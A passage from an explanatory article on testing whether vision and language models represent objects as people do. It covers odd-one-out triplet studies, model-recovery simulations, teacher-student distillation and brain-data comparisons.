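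The source model can lose at predicting its own answers because it had to learn its weights again from noisy answers, with only one answer per triplet. If the original fitting had changed its similarities a great deal, it had a lot to relearn, and a rival that started closer to people's similarities could predict the answers better. Avitan and Golan's statistical analysis fits this explanation, since the models that had changed most in the original fitting were the hardest to recover. Models that spread their information over many dimensions after fitting were also harder to recover.

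Recovery did not improve when the researchers reduced every model to 500 numbers per picture, so that all had equally many weights. The number of weights was therefore not the main problem. Identifying just the source's general type was also unreliable. With 30 models and 4.2 million triplets, the winner had the same type of training as the source (supervised, unsupervised or matching images with text) only 73.7% of the time. It had the same design as the source (convolutional network or vision transformer, the two main designs) 70.3% of the time.

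The errors were also systematic. One version of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text, often came first when another model was the source. Suppose, for illustration, that a model comes first in 28 of the 30 simulations where it is the source and in 28 of the 570 where it isn't. The test is then right in 93% of the first group and wrongly ranks the model first in only 5% of the second. But when the model comes first, there is only an even chance that it was the source, because 28 of its 56 first places are wrong.

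### Predicting people or identifying the model

Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations with less flexible adjustments: no weights, one weight per number, and a narrower table that reduced each picture to ten numbers. More flexible methods predicted human choices better but were worse at identifying the source. With the full table, several models came close to the noise ceiling for real human answers, and none was significantly better than all the others.

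The fish example shows where the trade-off comes from. Without fitting, models A and B make different predictions, so people's answers can distinguish them. Fitting improves model B's predictions by removing the difference between the two models, so people's answers can no longer distinguish them.

Linear probing may still suit someone who cares only about prediction, such as a person building a device that has to anticipate people's choices. For other purposes, scoring unadjusted models isn't a complete solution. The simulations generated and evaluated answers with the same kind of adjustment, so they showed better recovery without weights only when the source had no weights to find. If people's representations really are a reweighted version of a model's, a test without weights could reject that model.

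Avitan and Golan acknowledge several limits. They studied only the odd-one-out task, and the results may be better or worse for brain recordings. The exact percentages depend on which models are compared. Most importantly, the true human representation is never among the candidates in a real experiment, so some other model will always come first. Even perfect recovery would show only that a test can identify the right model when it is one of the candidates.

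The results are also compatible with all 20 fitted models being quite similar to people. Fitting had moved every model towards the same human data, so some were probably hard to tell apart because they had become alike. This is a serious problem for the conclusion that people must learn as the winning model did, though it hardly affects the claim that the adjusted models are human-like.

### Learning from people

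A model that learned from people will probably agree with them about many things. Whether this weakens a high alignment score as evidence depends on the claim. If the claim is that the model now has human-like structure, the source of that structure does not matter. A child who reads in a book that whales are mammals may come to group whales with dogs, and that grouping is still real. So is a language model's grouping of carrots with cabbages, even if the model learned it from recipes and shop catalogues.

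The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* (2025), a news item about the study of ChatGPT and Gemini, reports that such models can "spontaneously" develop human-like representations. This is fair if it means that nobody set out to teach them the odd-one-out task. If it means that they discovered the structure of these representations for themselves, a high alignment score is poor evidence. Using people's judgements as the reference is circular for that claim, because the models would probably have scored well even if they had only picked up the structure from human writing.

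The THINGS choices are public, so a model's training data could include some of them. Such contamination would undermine even the first claim, but testing with new triplets would solve that problem.

Learning from people also doesn't guarantee a high score, as the unadjusted SigLIP's 44.2% shows. Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of odd-one-out judgements, called Levels, from 473 people, using pictures from ImageNet. In some triplets, two pictures come from one category and the third from another. ViT-L, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, matched people's usual choice on about 94% of these, which is unsurprising, since it had been trained to tell those categories apart.

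Other triplets in Levels show three quite different categories, so people must decide which two are closest in a broader sense. ViT-B, a smaller classifier of the same design, matched people on only 36% of these, barely better than guessing. It had learned from its labels to tell a lizard from a lime, but not that a lizard has more in common with a fish than with a lime. It represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

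DINOv2, which learned from images without labels or captions, scored 57% on these broad comparisons, the highest score among the unadjusted vision models. This is better evidence that a model can develop some human-like structure without people naming things for it. People still took the photographs and chose what to put in them, so even DINOv2 had some indirect guidance.

A language model's alignment score may also depend on the training that follows its initial training on text. Studdiford and colleagues found that models with instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of how to respond to requests, were significantly closer to people than models without it. The tuning may have changed how these models represent objects, made them better at answering the question, or both. A measure based on answers can't easily separate these effects.

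Researchers sometimes want to study the dependence on human text itself. Griffiths and co-authors asked GPT models to judge how similar colours, musical pitches and other sensations are. The models' judgements correlated with people's on all six datasets and reproduced the colour wheel. The researchers took these correlations as a lower bound on how much information about the perceptual world language contains. Human influence on the text doesn't weaken that conclusion, because it is about what people's words convey.

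*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) similarly concludes that critical aspects of human concepts are learnable from text alone, without contact with the physical world. However, people who had such contact wrote the text, so the models still learned from people. Text also seems limited in what it conveys. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language models on about 4,442 words, and the models did not recover the features of concepts that depend on the senses and movement. The lack of colour dimensions in ChatGPT fits this result.

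### References one step removed from people

Many alignment scores compare a model with an embedding fitted to people's choices, such as the 66 THINGS dimensions from Hebart and colleagues, rather than with the choices themselves. Studdiford and colleagues scored language models this way. Avitan and Golan used another embedding, VICE, as a stand-in for human representations when they measured how far fitting had moved each model.

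An embedding fills in the triplets that nobody judged, but it also adds assumptions. The method that produced the 66 human dimensions allows no negative numbers and favours embeddings with many zeros. Du and colleagues used the same method on the models' choices and kept 66 dimensions to match the human set, so the two sets were bound to look alike in some ways. To check that the method doesn't produce sensible dimensions from any input, they also applied it to random representations, and nobody could interpret the results.

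An embedding can also predict people's judgments well without explaining how they see. VICE can't process photographs, so it can't make predictions about objects outside the original set. Avitan and Golan give this as a reason for studying neural networks, which can process new pictures.

Sometimes a model fills in part of the human reference. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* started from the 66 human dimensions, which came from one photograph per object. If that photograph showed a red apple, the dimensions would be wrong for a green one. The researchers therefore estimated the dimensions for the other photographs in THINGS with a version of CLIP, and used the estimates to predict brain responses. This was reasonable for predicting brain responses, since the brain data could reveal poor estimates. Using the same estimates to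 test whether CLIP is human-like would be much less reasonable, because CLIP helped produce them.

Muttenthaler and colleagues went further and had a model produce human-like judgements to train other models:

1. They fitted VICE to the THINGS choices, to estimate how likely people were to make each choice.
2. They adjusted SigLIP to match those probabilities. This adjusted model became the "teacher".
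3. They used the teacher to sort ImageNet's images into 500 clusters, and built 10 million triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another.
4. The teacher estimated the probability of each choice for every triplet.
5. They trained several other vision models, the "students", to reproduce these probabilities.

By the last step, there are two models between the students and the people. The researchers tested the students against human judgements, using the Levels dataset and several older ones in which people had rated pairs of objects or arranged pictures on a screen. If they had tested against the teacher's answers, a student that copied all the teacher's mistakes would have got a perfect score. Agreement with people improved on all these types of task, which shows that the teacher had passed on something that people share.

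On the broad comparisons in Levels, the students matched people's usual choice 66–69% of the time, compared with 36–57% for the same models before training. Agreement among people was 62%, but this doesn't show that the students match human judgment better than people do, because the researchers scored models and people differently. Five people judged each triplet. The researchers scored each model against the most common of the five answers, and each person against the most common answer among the other four.

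Suppose three people choose the canoe and two choose the dog. A model that chooses the canoe scores 100%. People can score at most 60% on this triplet, because each person is compared with the other four. The two who chose the dog disagree with the majority of those four, and each person who chose the canoe faces a two-two tie.

The student models clearly have human-like structure that did not arise by itself. Their improvement is evidence that the original models lacked some of that structure.

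### What would be stronger evidence?

Researchers can learn more from items on which models disagree. Suppose two models give the same answer to 950 of 1,000 random triplets, and on the other 50, people agree with the first model 40 times and the second 10 times. The models' overall scores would differ by only three points, but on a test using only triplets like those 50, they would score 80% and 20%. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing triplets on which the models disagree.

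Muttenthaler and colleagues tried a version of this test on cases where one of their student models disagreed with a comparison model that relied more on superficial features of style. People's judgements correlated strongly with the student model's but not with the comparison model's, and every participant agreed more often with the student model. This is good evidence that the student model is closer to people than the comparison model is, though a third model could be closer than either.

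Testing a model on new kinds of items can also show that it has learned a shortcut. If a model groups lizards with plants because both are often green, a test with many lizards and few plants may not reveal this. The broad comparisons in Levels revealed such problems in classifiers that performed well on ImageNet's own categories.

It also helps if a model predicts something about people that it wasn't fitted to. People tend to take longer over a choice when they are unsure. On the broad comparisons, the original models' uncertainty was almost unrelated to how long people took (correlations of −0.01 to 0.18), while the students' correlations were 0.48 to 0.51. This evidence isn't wholly independent, because the teacher had learned from estimates of how much people disagree, but response times weren't used in training.

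Brain recordings avoid the problem that a judgement shows only what a person chose. Du and colleagues compared the models' dimensions with fMRI data from four people who had looked at photographs of natural scenes. They used RSA and voxel-wise encoding, which fits the dimensions to the activity of each voxel. They compared the results with how well the human dimensions did:

| Score relative to the human dimensions | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision |
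|---|---|---|
| RSA | About 60% | About 85% |
| Voxel-wise encoding | About 90% | Nearly 100% |

The more flexible method brought both models closer to the human result and to each other, much as Avitan and Golan would expect. The RSA figures are therefore probably the better guide to how the two models differ. Du and colleagues also had to fit more models to estimate each photograph's dimensions, which may explain some of the match.

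Comparing models with brain data doesn't remove the effect of human writing either. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* cites evidence that language models' representations of captions align with brain responses to the matching pictures. The caption writers had already decided what was important in each picture, so some of this alignment may reflect agreement between the writer and the viewer.

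Interventions could provide evidence that an alignment score doesn't. Suppose model A has one feature for "animal" and another for "red", while model B has one feature equal to their sum and another equal to "animal" minus "red". You can calculate model A's features exactly from model B's, so a linear transformation would make the two models match perfectly. But setting model A's "animal" feature to zero leaves "red" the same, whereas setting either of model B's features to zero changes both "animal" and "red".

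In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) separate these two kinds of match. They call it translation when one model's representations can be mapped to another's, and concept consistency when the individual features also correspond. Using tests that include interventions, they found that training for one doesn't reliably produce the other. A good score from linear probing could therefore hide the difference between models A and B.

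They also checked their measure against people. Participants saw the images that most strongly activated a feature in one model, then picked the images that went with the matching feature in another. Their odds of choosing correctly were 1.5 times as high for features with high alignment scores as for those with low scores. If they chose correctly 60% of the time for low-scoring features, for instance, they would do so about 69% of the time for high-scoring ones. The difference is modest, but it suggests that the measure tracks something people can see.

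These comparisons were between models. Nobody can set one feature of a person's representation to zero, so the nearest equivalent for comparing a model with people is to change the context or the instructions and see whether both change their answers in the same way. The picture of a deer that changed which object was the odd one out is an example of a change in context.

Finally, human-like representations might help a model learn or cope with unfamiliar data. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this on several tasks. When given a single labelled example of each class in ten image datasets, the students did better than the original models in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did better when the training and test images showed different subtypes of the same category. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that models tend to misclassify and people find easier, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage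 points.

This is the most useful result for anyone who wants a better vision model. A model that had only learned to imitate people on one task would be unlikely to improve so widely. But a model can become more reliable without becoming more like a person, and some of the gain may have come from the extra training on ImageNet. Human judgements also contain mistakes and contradictions, so Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that a perfect match with people may not always be desirable. They would like future models to learn from human knowledge without copying its flaws.
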